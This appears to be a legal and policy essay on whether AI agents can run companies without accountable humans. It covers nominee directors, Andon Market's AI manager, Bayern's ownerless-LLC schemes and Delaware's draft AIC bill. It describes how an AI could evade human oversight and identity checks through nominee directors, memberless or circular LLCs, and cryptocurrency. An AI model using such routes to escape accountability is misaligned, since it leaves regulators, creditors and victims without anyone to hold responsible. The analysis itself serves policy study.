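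A company in that position would have no truthful way to complete the form. The instructions require an entry for the responsible party, and the IRS won't issue an EIN to an applicant who leaves out required information. The rule would therefore stop a new company from getting an EIN, but only if the applicant was honest about having no controller. A company that lost its last controller after getting an EIN would keep the number, because the IRS assigns it permanently. The company would have 60 days to report the change, but the instructions are written for companies that have a new responsible party to report.

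## The view that these rules produce only a signature

The tax form stops only applicants who admit that nobody controls the company. Journalists and anti-corruption campaigners who trace hidden owners would expect most applicants in that position to name somebody. They have found thousands of companies whose directors signed the papers but made no decisions. If people will do this for a human owner they have never met, they might also do it for an AI agent, perhaps without realizing it is an AI.

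### The "sham directors" of 2012

Much of the evidence comes from a joint investigation by the Guardian, the BBC programme Panorama and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The launch article, the Center for Public Integrity's *Secrecy for Sale* (25 November 2012), identifies 28 nominee directors who posed as the public faces of more than 21,500 companies, an average of almost 770 each. ICIJ's *Faux Corporate Directors Stand in for Fraudsters, Despots and Spies* puts the highest individual totals at about 4,000.

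NPR's *The 38-Year-Old Woman Who Controls More Than 1,200 Companies* (2012) quotes the Guardian's account of one such director, Sarah Petre-Mears. According to official records, she controlled more than 1,200 companies in the Caribbean, Ireland, New Zealand and the UK. The UK register gave 12 addresses for her, none of them a real home. The Guardian concluded that the directorships were a sham, because for years a courier had brought her batches of company papers, which she was paid cash to sign. She did not want to discuss the allegations. Even a director who worked 2,000 hours a year could give each of 1,200 companies only 100 minutes a year, which leaves little time for the oversight expected under company law.

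Some nominees promised in writing not to use their own judgement. ICIJ quotes a 2010 declaration in which a director agreed to "only act upon instruction from the beneficial owners". A firm in Panama assured clients that the nominees it supplied would be "completely ignorant to the happenings of your corporation".

Nominee services are not illegal in themselves, and nominees generally say that they protect legitimate privacy. Jason Sharman, a scholar of offshore secrecy, told ICIJ that most companies with nominees are doing "pretty boring things". It would therefore be unfair to treat every nominee as a criminal's accomplice. But Sharman's point doesn't support the view that a human director is an accountable person, because a director who knows nothing about a company is no better at supervising it when its business is legitimate.

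Sometimes the person named had not agreed to sign anything. Two Latvian names, Stan Gorin and Erik Vanagels, appeared on the papers of hundreds of companies around the world. In 2011 a Ukrainian television journalist found the real Gorin, an insurance broker in Riga who denied all knowledge of the companies. The journalist never found Vanagels, whom one woman described as a half-blind vagrant. The UK's new identity checks should make it harder to use a stranger's name without consent, but people can still agree to let others use their names.

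The trade in nominee directorships survived the British government's attempt to end it in 1999. Its centre was Sark, a small island in the English Channel whose 600 residents at one point held 15,000 directorships between them. The government went to court to disqualify one islander who was signing company documents by the thousand, and announced a "fatal blow" against nominee directorships. ICIJ's *‘Fatal Blow’ Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All* reports that the nominees moved to places such as Cyprus, Dubai, Mauritius, Vanuatu and Nevis and carried on. Eight people linked to a single firm, Atlas Corporate Services, had held directorships of 3,613 UK companies and another 1,830 in the British Virgin Islands.

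### SP Trading and New Zealand's resident directors

In December 2009, Thai police intercepted a cargo plane carrying 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons. A New Zealand company called SP Trading had leased the plane. RNZ's *Company denies involvement in illegal arms trade* (2010) describes SP Trading as one of hundreds of shell companies set up by GT Group, a business in Vanuatu. GT Group's marketing director, Ian Taylor, denied any part in illegal activity.

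SP Trading's only director was Lu Zhang, an office manager in Auckland who worked for the Taylor family. Asher (2011), the High Court judge who heard her appeal in *Lu Zhang v Ministry of Economic Development*, found that her employer had passed control of the company to the people behind the shipment without her knowledge. She knew nothing of what the company did, but she was the only person prosecuted over the events connected to the flight.

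Zhang had pleaded guilty to 74 charges of making a false statement, one for each company she directed, because she had given her office address where the form asked for her home address. The maximum penalty was five years in prison, but the lower court convicted her without imposing any further penalty. Asher dismissed her appeal, while accepting that the arms would have travelled whichever address she gave. For campaigners, the case is close to a perfect example because the law required a human director and the authorities found her easily, but prosecuting her did nothing to punish whoever had leased the plane.

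New Zealand's government responded by trying to make the named human more useful. It first proposed to let foreign-run companies choose between a director living in the country and a local "resident agent", an administrative contact for investigators. Its business ministry, MBIE, then argued against the agent option in its assessment of the reform, *Enhancements to the Companies and Limited Partnerships Acts*. The ministry reasoned that agents would have no duty to know anything about the company and an interest in not finding out.

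According to the ministry, foreign police and other agencies had asked about 391 New Zealand companies since 2006 that they suspected of involvement in crime. Of 341 of these companies, 97% had no director living in New Zealand. Less than 1% of all registered companies had no director in either New Zealand or Australia.

Officials also foresaw the campaigners' objection. They expected some residents to act as "proxy" directors who would sign away their day-to-day powers, and they already knew of New Zealanders willing to serve for a very low fee. MBIE conceded that determined shell companies would get around the rule. It argued that a proxy would still carry more legal liability than an agent, and that bans and prosecutions would discourage proxies over time.

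Parliament passed the reform in 2014. It required each company to have at least one director who lived in New Zealand, or who lived in Australia and also directed a company there. According to NZBusiness' *New requirements for incorporated companies*, the rule applied to new companies from 1 May 2015 and to existing ones from 29 October. The New Zealand Law Society's *Registrar of Companies looks at Companies Register changes* reports that the registrar removed 2,433 companies that December because they had no such director.

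This is some of the better evidence against the campaigners. If a signature were always cheap and easy to get, fewer companies should have been removed from the register. MBIE had estimated that the rule would affect about 4,200 companies, and the number removed was more than half that, although the two counts are some years apart. But many of the removed companies may have been empty shells that nobody thought worth saving. Owners with a real use for a New Zealand company, including criminals, had the most reason to find a proxy, and we can't tell from the removals how many did.

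According to MBIE's *2014 changes to the Companies Act and Limited Partnerships Act*, the 2014 reform also made it a crime for a director to knowingly cause the company serious loss in bad faith, or to dishonestly run up debts when it is insolvent. A prosecutor might struggle to prove either against a proxy who had deliberately avoided learning about the company's affairs.

### People with hundreds of companies on the UK register

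A public register lets campaigners look at every company at once, whereas leaked files and scandals draw attention to the worst cases. Global Witness (2018), an anti-corruption group, worked with volunteer data scientists to analyse the UK's register of people with significant control (PSCs), which had opened two years earlier. They found 31 PSCs who each controlled more than 100 companies. Together, these 31 people controlled more than 9,000 companies, roughly 0.2% of those covered.

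Directorships were far more concentrated. Global Witness counted over 800 directors who each served more than 100 companies, so together they held at least 80,000 board seats. The group took the gap between 31 and 800 as a sign that the register was working, because companies that had long used nominee directors now had to disclose who really controlled them.

Part of the gap arose because a company could also declare that it had no PSC, and Companies House did not ask for evidence. About 335,000 companies had done so. Many had a good reason, such as having no shareholder with more than a quarter of the shares, but 761 of the 335,000 had the same director, a man with convictions for fraud and tax evasion.

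A person can also have a long list of companies for innocent reasons. In 2018, the person with the longest list, at 1,193 companies, said that his investment company secured trade marks and domain names for start-ups. The person with the second-longest list, at 997, ran a business that forms companies for customers, and most of the 997 were dormant, probably waiting for buyers. Global Witness treated its findings as reasons to look more closely, not as proof of wrongdoing.

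Global Witness' *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks* repeated the exercise a year later and found that the number of companies these prolific PSCs controlled had fallen to 6,711. But Tax Justice Network's *Uncovering hidden power in the UK's PSC register* (2025) still found one person listed as the beneficial owner of 1,296 entities and another with 1,064. Open Ownership's *Insights from the UK's People with Significant Control register*, which presents the same research, says such cases raise concerns about nominees.

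### What a signature costs

ICIJ found nominees who charged as little as $90, but genuine directors cost much more. MBIE cited a 2011 survey in which New Zealand directors earned about NZ$33,000 on average, and estimated the fee at a few thousand dollars for a very small company. Most of the difference presumably pays for the director's attention, since a genuine director has to read the accounts of every extra company, while a nominee only has to sign a few more papers.

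A nominee director who charges each company $90 a year, less than many software subscriptions cost, would earn $108,000 from 1,200 companies. If each company needs 20 minutes of signing a year, the work takes 400 hours, or ten working weeks, and pays $270 an hour.

The fee also has to cover the nominee's legal risk, which grows with every company. If each company carried a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a $50,000 fine or legal bill, the expected cost would be $50 per company, more than half the $90 fee. A nominee with 1,200 companies would expect about one such bill a year. Nominees who accept $90 must either think the risk is far lower or not consider it.

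A cap on directorships, such as Ireland's, prevents nominees from serving large numbers of companies. If the limit were 25 companies, the nominee in the example would earn only $2,250 at the old price, and would need to charge each client $4,320 to make the same income as before. At that price, the client could instead hire a director who reads the accounts. Covering the same companies as the 28 nominees of 2012 would have taken 860 people, and any of the additional nominees might reveal the arrangement.

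But a cap doesn't do much to stop people who want only a little extra money from becoming nominees. Finance Uncovered's *Seychelles secrets* describes an agency whose 32 nominees, including its office administrator and its cleaner, fronted hundreds of UK firms. Under a cap of 25 companies each, they could have fronted 800. Sark's 15,000 directorships also averaged 25 per resident, so a cap of 25 would have mattered there only because some islanders held far more than that.

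Caps also need enforcement, and one country's cap may not cover posts in another. ICIJ found one former Sark resident publicly listed as a director of more than 1,000 Irish companies, though that total may include posts the person had already left. Caps would probably raise the price of a signature but leave it affordable for a business with substantial income.

### Who stands behind Andon Market

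In all these cases the hidden owner was human, as far as anyone knows, so the argument about AI needs a further step. The obvious place to look for it is Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna. Its website calls it the city's first "AI-owned" boutique and gives Luna the title of owner.

The legal position is more conventional. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who run Andon Labs, signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the shop's owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Even Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, says Andon Labs provided the lease and the employees.

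Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. It is less clear whose name is on the shop's bank account. The account can't legally be Luna's, so it most likely belongs to Andon Labs or another company the founders control.

A dismissal in August 2026 suggests that Petersson's description of the company's shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers is slightly too strong. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote. Luna recommended the dismissal after repeated warnings, but Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

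Andon Market therefore shows that people will take a job under an AI manager when a human-run company is responsible for their wages. Its founders own the business, give interviews about it and can shut it down, so they are not nominees. Nobody there has had to decide whether to accept a directorship from software with no human behind it.

The shop is also a limited test of whether an AI could afford a nominee. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a summary of a local news report, reports that the shop is losing money fast, but a business doesn't have to be very successful to pay $90 for a nominee. An agent with access to a company's account can pay a nominee's invoice as easily as a supplier's.

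### Whether an AI could rely on a nominee

Nominee directors already work at a distance from the companies they serve. A director who receives papers by courier, knows nothing about the business and has never met the owner could serve an AI-run company without learning that an AI runs it. This is the campaigners' best argument, because the same features that hid human owners would also hide the fact that a company had no human owner.

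But nominees can stop cooperating. The lawyer for Jesse Hester, the founder of Atlas, told ICIJ that Hester could refuse to sign documents, change who controlled the bank accounts, enter into contracts and resign. The lawyer was arguing that Hester was a genuine director, but the same powers would make any nominee dangerous to an owner who had no other way to control the company. When NPR reporters bought an offshore company and asked to meet its directors, the directors promptly quit. In Zhang's case, Asher observed that an employee can always refuse such instructions, although Zhang had followed them 74 times.

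Theft is a bigger problem. A nominee who earns $90 a year and can reach an account holding $50,000 could steal more than 550 years' worth of fees. The company could sue, but directors normally decide whether a company sues, and the thief would be its only director. Shareholders can usually replace a director, but an AI can't own shares. In the lamp shop, the founder could remove a cousin who stole and have the company sue. The agent would be relying on the founder's legal rights, and without a human owner it would have none to rely on.

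A hidden human owner has less of an advantage over an AI than this suggests. A money launderer can hardly ask a judge to confirm that the money is theirs, yet the nominee trade has lasted for decades. It seems to depend less on lawsuits than on repeat business, and on agencies that would lose their other clients if their nominees stole. An AI could offer repeat business too. However, nominees may be afraid to steal from a criminal owner in a way they would not be with an online shop.

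An identity check could also stop an AI that went through an agency. Hester's lawyer said that the accountants and intermediaries involved had checked their clients' identities, and the head of a London agency told ICIJ that he obtained "full proof of identity" from every customer. An AI has no passport, so it would need a careless agency, of which researchers have found many in tests, or another human willing to pose as the client. That person would know more than the nominee and could betray the arrangement just as easily.

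A nominee might also persuade the AI to hand over its money. Slashdot recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated an earlier AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, after which it went bankrupt. Newer agents seem harder to fool. Lichtenberg reports that when Fortune journalists tested an Andon Labs agent in 2026, it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that cited senior staff by name. But these journalists were strangers making odd requests. An agent would have better reason to believe a director, who has a real title and legal authority.

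Investigators could use the same authority. A nominee who knows nothing about the business can still tell them who sends the papers and who pays the fee. As a director, the nominee may also be able to hand over the company's records or ask the bank to block its account, which is more than investigators could get from the software. But investigators first need a reason to contact the nominee. The judge who sentenced Zhang noted that people who gave a false address usually got a letter asking them to explain, and Zhang's case reached court only after a planeload of weapons had drawn public attention to SP Trading.

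## The view that a company can be set up with no human in control

A company that depends on a nominee director is at risk if the nominee steals, resigns or talks to investigators. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that a company run by software may not need a nominee. On Bayern's reading, the laws of some US states already allow a person to form an LLC, bind it to follow a computer program, and then leave it with no human owner or manager.

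In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) started from the fact that Bitcoin lets a program hold and send money without a bank account. Bayern proposed using an LLC so that the program could, in effect, also own property and make contracts. The argument doesn't require the software to be intelligent or to be given rights of its own.

This view depends on the operating agreement, the contract that sets out how an LLC makes decisions. The lamp shop's agreement could require the LLC to buy whatever stock the agent orders. Each order would then be an act of the LLC under its own rules. Some lawyers might call such an agreement too vague to enforce, but Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer ones.

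A founder who stays on as the only member can rewrite the agreement at any time, so the software controls the company only as long as the founder allows it. Bayern makes the more radical claim that the founder can leave the company.

### An LLC without members

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes the method. A founder forms an LLC as its only member, has it adopt an operating agreement that defers to the software, transfers the software and any equipment to the LLC, and then resigns. The dispute is mostly about whether the LLC can continue to exist after its only member resigns.

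Three statutes give Bayern some support:

- Section 701(a)(4) of New York's LLC law dissolves an LLC that has no members, but not immediately. Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 comparison of four countries, note that it allows a gap of 180 days or whatever other period the operating agreement provides.
- Section 701(a)(3) of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a template for state laws, allows 90 days. Its official comment treats this as a default rule, which an operating agreement can change.
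- Virginia's statute lets an LLC begin without any members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last one.

The weakness is that legislators seem to have written these provisions for temporary gaps. The uniform act, for example, allows "shelf" companies, which a dealer forms in advance and keeps until someone buys them. Bayern concedes that an empty shelf company is different from one that trades. A judge could accept that the agreement may extend the gap but still decide that it must eventually end.

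### Two LLCs that own each other

In Bayern's alternative, the founder forms two LLCs, has each adopt an agreement that defers to the software, makes each a member of the other, and resigns from both. Each LLC then has one member, so the rules on memberless LLCs don't apply.

This version relies on the provisions that let one company be a member of another. It also relies on LLC statutes typically having no equivalent to section 160(c) of Delaware's corporation law, which bars a corporation from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls. Bayern adds that neither LLC would need to vote anyway, because the agreements already settle who decides.

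LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, calls the reading that allows a memberless LLC "questionable" but accepts that the pair of LLCs would work. The pair fits the wording of the statutes better. It is weakest if a court looks past the wording. Each LLC owns the other and neither adds any money or judgement of its own, so a court might treat the two as one business that nobody owns.

Bayern also describes an LLC that keeps its human members but makes them powerless. It could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to vote against everything. The arrangement is vulnerable because a member can ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked LLC, but courts rarely do so. A New York appeals court has held that deadlock matters only if the company can't achieve its purpose under its operating agreement. Such an LLC would have far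 more people to name than any statute requires, but none of them could control it.

### Competition between states

LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, extends Bayern's idea and finds it much more alarming. LoPucki defines an "algorithmic entity" as one in which decisions are made, without human participation, by an algorithm that its creator can no longer modify. LoPucki argues that corporations can become algorithmic entities too, because a Delaware corporation's certificate can replace the board with another manager.

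LoPucki tested part of this view by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate states that it has no board and that BA 230 LLC manages it. Delaware accepted the certificate and, later, an annual report that named no director. In August 2017 the state still listed the corporation as in good standing. The test is good evidence that Delaware's filing system doesn't require a human director, but much weaker evidence of how a court would rule. It also still involved a human, since LoPucki completed the annual report himself.

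Bayern wrote that legislators who disliked ownerless LLCs could easily amend their statutes. LoPucki replies that an amendment would achieve little, because a business can register in one state and trade in another while the first state's rules still govern its internal affairs. States also have a financial reason to offer loose rules. Registrations brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005, according to LoPucki. If one state banned algorithmic entities, their founders could register elsewhere and existing entities could move, so LoPucki thinks a ban would fail until nearly every jurisdiction had adopted it.

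LoPucki calls regulating such entities "virtually impossible", which is probably too strong. New Zealand tightened its director rule after the SP Trading affair, even though this meant removing thousands of companies from its register. Competition between jurisdictions also mainly affects the rules on a company's internal affairs. A state that can't choose who manages a foreign company can still tax it, license it and regulate its bank.

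The two scholars also disagree about how much the missing human matters. Bayern saw few drawbacks, since software with one willing human collaborator can already do nearly everything that an ownerless company could. LoPucki answers that a human controller might refuse to commit a serious crime, or might fear prison, while software could copy itself into new companies as fast as it could register them. The nominee scandals suggest that a human who never looks at the business restrains it very little. But investigators can at least question a nominee, and they might not have that option with an ownerless company.

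### What a court might do

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, argues that courts would not let an LLC outlive its last member. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so in Scherer's view an LLC with no members is no longer an LLC. Bayern points out that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for a period without members. This is a good answer to the claim that a memberless LLC can't exist, but it doesn't show that one can exist indefinitely.

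Bayern adds that dissolution would not end the company at once. A dissolved LLC continues while someone, not necessarily a member, settles its affairs, which can take years. In theory, software could also do this work. However, this stage exists to close the business, so it would be a poor basis for an online shop meant to keep operating.

Scherer objects more broadly that the result is absurd and that courts would refuse to honour it, as they refuse other technical abuses of a statute. Bayern asks who would bring the case and what they would want. In Bayern's example, an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out about the robot eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. The neighbours have lost nothing, and a judge who dissolved the LLC would have to decide who should get the house. Bayern also notes that lawyers once thought single-owner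 companies were an abuse of the law, and that these are now common.

The example is persuasive partly because the robot has done no harm. A supplier cheated by the LLC would have reason to sue, and would probably ask the court to hold the founder responsible. Even without a theory about robots, the judge could be suspicious of a founder who had set everything up, kept benefiting and then claimed to have left. Bayern sets aside the question of whether ownerless companies would make fraud too hard to police.

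Another objection is that a human has to start the process. Bayern's method begins with a human founder, so it doesn't show that an AI could form its first company alone. But the AI might need a human only once, because companies can form other companies. Bayern compares legal personhood to fire, which anyone who has it can pass on.

No court is known to have ruled on a company of this kind. Bayern's 2019 essay predicts how judges would reason but cites no decision about a memberless LLC controlled by software. The cases it cites concern ordinary business disputes, such as deadlocks between human owners.

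### English, German and Swiss law

Outside the US, Bayern and colleagues found less room for companies without humans. A UK company needs at least one human director, which rules out exclusive control by software. They examined these other forms:

| Legal form | Can it exist without owners? | Which humans it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| UK limited liability partnership | Perhaps for a time | None, if companies are its members |
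| German GmbH | For a transitional period, on the prevailing view | Its managing directors |
| Swiss corporation or LLC | No | At least one director or managing officer |
| Swiss foundation | Yes, it never has owners | Normally at least three trustees |

The UK partnership comes closest to Bayern's LLC. It is supposed to have two members, and one who knowingly carries on alone for more than six months becomes personally liable for its debts. But if both members resigned together, nobody would be left to bear that liability, and the partnership would not close automatically. Bayern and colleagues think a partnership without members would be unstable, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and with no members to approve its accounts it would eventually be struck off the register. As of 2017, they knew of no litigation over such an arrangement. Keeping two companies as members would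 be safer, but if these were UK companies, each would need a human director.

German lawyers have debated the ownerless GmbH since 1915. One can arise by accident, for instance when a sole owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. One of the main objections has been that such a company has nobody to make its decisions, but Bayern and colleagues observe that software could now make them. The company would still need a human managing director. In 2016 the German Constitutional Court found that a similar rule reserving a post for humans did not violate companies' rights.

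Swiss law does not allow the circular version, in which a company owns all of its own shares, directly or through a subsidiary. A foundation can exist without owners, but it must have a permissible purpose and a human board, and a public authority supervises it permanently.

These findings are hard to reconcile with LoPucki's claim that algorithms can lawfully control most types of company in most countries. This may partly be because LoPucki also counts companies whose human directors always follow the software's instructions. By that definition, an algorithm can control a company that has a human director, but the company still has a named human with legal duties.

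### Starting a company and operating one

Two people involved in Delaware's current plans have described existing law in ways that seem to conflict. One of them, Norm Ai founder John Nay, made the bolder claim with the law professor Daniel Gervais. Gervais and Nay (2023) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* that the legal system may be readier for AI agents than many people believe. In a newspaper article, they added that the LLC laws of several states do not require humans to oversee an LLC's operations. They gave the example of an LLC that had no members because its partners had all died.

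Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, was more cautious. At a meeting of the state's AI commission in mid-2025, she said that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" built into the state's rules, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. The article doesn't list them, but the most obvious one is the requirement to give the registered agent a human contact person.

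A year later, in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) repeated Nay's view that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. They attributed the view to "one of us", so Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, did not necessarily adopt it.

Both statements could be true, since Nay was writing about operating a company and Patibanda-Sanchez about starting one. A person could handle the steps that require a human when the LLC is formed, then leave software to run it, which is roughly Bayern's method. Nay's wording is also careful, because a judge could still find that a law prevents something it doesn't *clearly* prevent. The article cites no court decision, and its authors are promoting Delaware's draft bill, which would give such companies an explicit legal basis.

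### The tax number and the bank account

Even if Bayern is right about company law, an ownerless LLC would still have to deal with the IRS and, in most cases, a bank. A memberless LLC has no ultimate owner to name as the responsible party on its EIN application. If two LLCs own each other, tracing their ownership leads in a circle.

Banks have a similar problem, since the international standard on money laundering defines a beneficial owner as a natural person. LoPucki points out that an algorithmic entity could hire human agents to open its account. LoPucki also cites tests by Jason Sharman, a scholar of offshore secrecy, that show how little some banks used to ask for. Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation whose papers did not mention him, and opened an online account for it at one of the five largest US banks. The bank did ask for a human's driving licence, but it accepted an unnotarised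 scan that showed an old address. The tests are from 2011 or earlier, so banks may be stricter now.

A company could avoid banks by using only cryptocurrency, which is why Bayern began with Bitcoin. This might suit a service that resells online storage to customers who pay in cryptocurrency. It would be much harder for the lamp shop, whose suppliers and delivery firms mostly expect ordinary money. Using only cryptocurrency would also not remove the need for a tax number.

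So tax and banking rules, rather than company law, require a human to appear. But these checks work best at the start, when the founder in Bayern's method is still there. The founder could truthfully be named on the tax application and at the bank, then resign. The LLC would keep its tax number, and the bank might not find out about the resignation, because LLCs don't have to publish their operating agreements or, in Delaware, the names of their members.

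Fagan worries that AI businesses with no traceable owner would escape tax and undercut competitors that pay it. Fagan would let the first person who gains access to an ownerless AI and takes custody of it become its owner, with a bounty if the AI isn't worth having. This would be harder to apply to Bayern's LLC, which has no owner but is itself the legal owner of the software.

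## The view that the law should register the AI manager openly

Fagan would look for an owner after an AI business had lost one. Delaware's draft bill would require an owner from the start and make the company declare publicly that an AI manages it. On this view, requiring a human manager only encourages founders to name someone who doesn't manage anything. A register that listed AI-run companies as such would at least be accurate, and the law could concentrate on who owns them and whether they can pay for the harm they do.

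Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who presented the plan to the public, doubt that a ban on AI-run companies would work. They expect such businesses to move offshore, or onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach, if US law makes no place for them. A legal form of their own would give claimants a defined party to sue and make the AI's conduct easier to trace. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the proposal, told a June meeting that Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware. He added that nobody is clearly accountable when such agents make mistakes.

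Werbach writes in *Agents, Inc* that before the law can deal with AI agents at all, someone must be able to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm, and establish who gave the agent its authority. For financial or very risky business, there must also be money to pay claims. The Delaware draft tries to provide all of these, but does better on some than others.

### What the company would have to declare

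The draft of 2 June 2026 has two parts. One sets up a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which a committee can exempt businesses from particular state rules. The other creates the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which can pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

An AIC's name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company", "A.I.C." or "AIC". Its certificate of formation would name the company, its registered agent and its only member, give a reasonably detailed statement of purpose, and state that an AI agent manages and conducts the business. The certificate could not include anything else. Anyone could therefore learn from the register that software runs the lamp shop, which no existing form would show. The register would not identify the software, and it might not name any human.

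The draft treats outsiders as knowing whatever is in a company's filings, so a supplier could not easily complain later that it had not realised it was dealing with an AI.

The AI could not form the company itself. Under the draft, the future member or their agent must sign the AIC's certificate, affirming under penalty of perjury that the information is accurate. Someone who loses money by relying on a false filing can claim damages from the signer, the member, the AIC or a person who caused the signature, but only from those who knew at the time that it was false.

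The more revealing information goes into documents that the company doesn't have to file. The operating agreement must summarise the AI's structure, abilities and training. The AI must document every action it takes in a signed record, and the member must do the same. If the lamp shop's agent kept such a log honestly, an investigator would know more about its decisions than about those of most human shopkeepers.

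The definition of an AI agent covers software that pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The shop's software might therefore not qualify if a careful founder reviewed every order.

During the trial, an AIC would also have to tell a "counterparty" certain things before dealing with it, including its member's name and contact details, that the test is temporary, that the liability shield exists, and how to complain. But the draft defines a counterparty as an entity, which excludes individuals, and allows tests only with counterparties. Read literally, the draft would let the lamp shop sell to hotels but not to someone who wanted a lamp for their bedroom. This may be a drafting slip, since Callahan presented the plan as a way to protect "ordinary Delawareans". If it isn't, the trial would produce little evidence on how an AI-run company treats consumers.

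### The money behind the company

An AIC would have to be "adequately capitalized", which is a stricter test than an ordinary LLC faces. It must:

- be able to continue as a going concern;
- have enough capital for its type of business;
- be able to pay its debts as they fall due;
- have total assets greater than its liabilities plus a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets;
- hold at least that minimum amount in cash or something close to cash.

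The liabilities include contingent ones, such as a pending lawsuit that the company might lose.

Suppose the minimum is $50,000. The lamp shop, now an AIC that supplies hotels, has $200,000 in assets, including $60,000 in cash, and $100,000 in debts. It passes both numerical tests, because its assets exceed $150,000 and its cash exceeds $50,000. Then a faulty batch of lamps sets fire to a hotel, and a court orders the shop to pay $2 million. The shop now needs assets of more than $2.15 million and is $1.95 million short.

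It isn't clear whether the member would have to pay the difference. One section protects the member from the AIC's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise", if they are liable only because they are the member. Another requires the member to "make additional capital contributions as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a third lets creditors enforce that duty. Taken literally, the duty to contribute would make the member a guarantor of whatever the AI did, and the hotel could collect the $1.95 million from the member. A court might avoid this result by holding that the duty covers ordinary losses and not a sudden judgment, but the draft doesn't make that distinction.

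A separate rule applies when a claimant argues that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent. The member is not liable on that ground if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the act. The hotel would have to look at the shop's accounts for the day the shop sold the lamps, not the day of the fire.

Even a well-funded AIC would not protect a member who used it for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft's definition of "willful" includes cases where the violator should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. But the claimant would still have to show that the member *used* the AIC for the violation, and a founder who had not looked at the shop for a year could plausibly deny using it for anything.

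The remaining exception is harder on inattentive owners. A member is liable if they "caused or allowed" the AIC to do business that they knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. If the lamp shop's agent began lending money to hotels, the founder could not use never having checked as a defense. But the exception would not apply if the agent sold dangerous lamps, because selling lamps is within the shop's purpose. The draft thus gives owners a strong reason to watch for changes in the AI's line of business, but less reason to monitor how well it runs the existing one.

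### What the AI knew and intended

Many legal claims depend on someone's state of mind. To prove fraud, a claimant usually has to show that someone knew a statement was false and meant others to rely on it. If a human manager made the statement, lawyers can question the manager. If software made it, a defendant could argue that a program doesn't know or intend anything, and that the humans knew nothing because they weren't involved.

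To deal with this, the draft presumes that an AI agent and its AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intends its acts and the consequences that an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen.

If a hotel asked whether the lamps had passed a fire test, and the agent said yes despite a supplier's email in its files reporting that they had failed, the hotel would not have to prove what the agent "believed". The presumption might cover an email that the agent never retrieved while composing its answer. It could go much further, because a capable model can derive an enormous number of facts from its training. Companies could presumably rebut the presumption in extreme cases, but the draft has no rule on how.

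These provisions are among the draft's best ideas. They would help a claimant against any AI-run company, and a legislature could adopt them without creating a new type of company. However, they apply to the agent and the AIC, not to the member. Even if the hotel proved that the shop lied, it could collect only what the shop had, unless it could show that one of the exceptions applied to the member.

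### When the owner is another company, or disappears

The draft blocks the simplest form of Bayern's method. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, without the grace period that some LLC statutes allow. An individual stops being the member when they die, go bankrupt or are found by a court to be unable to perform the role, and a company stops being the member when it dissolves or goes bankrupt. The last member's legal representative "may" then wind up the business but does not have to. If nobody did, the agent might keep trading until someone asked the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to appoint a receiver.

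An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, but a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC can. During the trial, the member must be one of these, because only an "entity" can apply to join, the applicant becomes the member, and the definition of an entity excludes individuals. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the member as "a person or an entity", which is true of the part of the draft that creates the AIC but not of the rules for the trial.

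The lamp shop's founder would therefore have to form a second company, perhaps an LLC called Lamp Holdings, and make it the member. The duty to add capital would fall on Lamp Holdings, so its value to the hotel would depend on how much money Lamp Holdings had. If Lamp Holdings had $10,000 in the bank, the hotel could enforce the duty and collect $10,000. To get more, the hotel would have to persuade a court to disregard the LLC as well, or show that the founder had personally done something wrong.

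The member must also designate a human "member representative" to act for it. The representative's name and contact details go to the registered agent, not on the certificate. Suppose the founder gives the job to the cousin. Under the draft, the cousin would take on surprisingly little:

- If the cousin signs a filing, they risk a perjury charge for false information, and damages if they knew it was false.
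- By accepting the post, the cousin agrees that Delaware courts can hear cases against them about the AIC, even after they have left. This settles where someone can sue the cousin, but doesn't create a reason to sue.
- The cousin remains liable under ordinary law for their own wrongdoing, such as taking part in a fraud.

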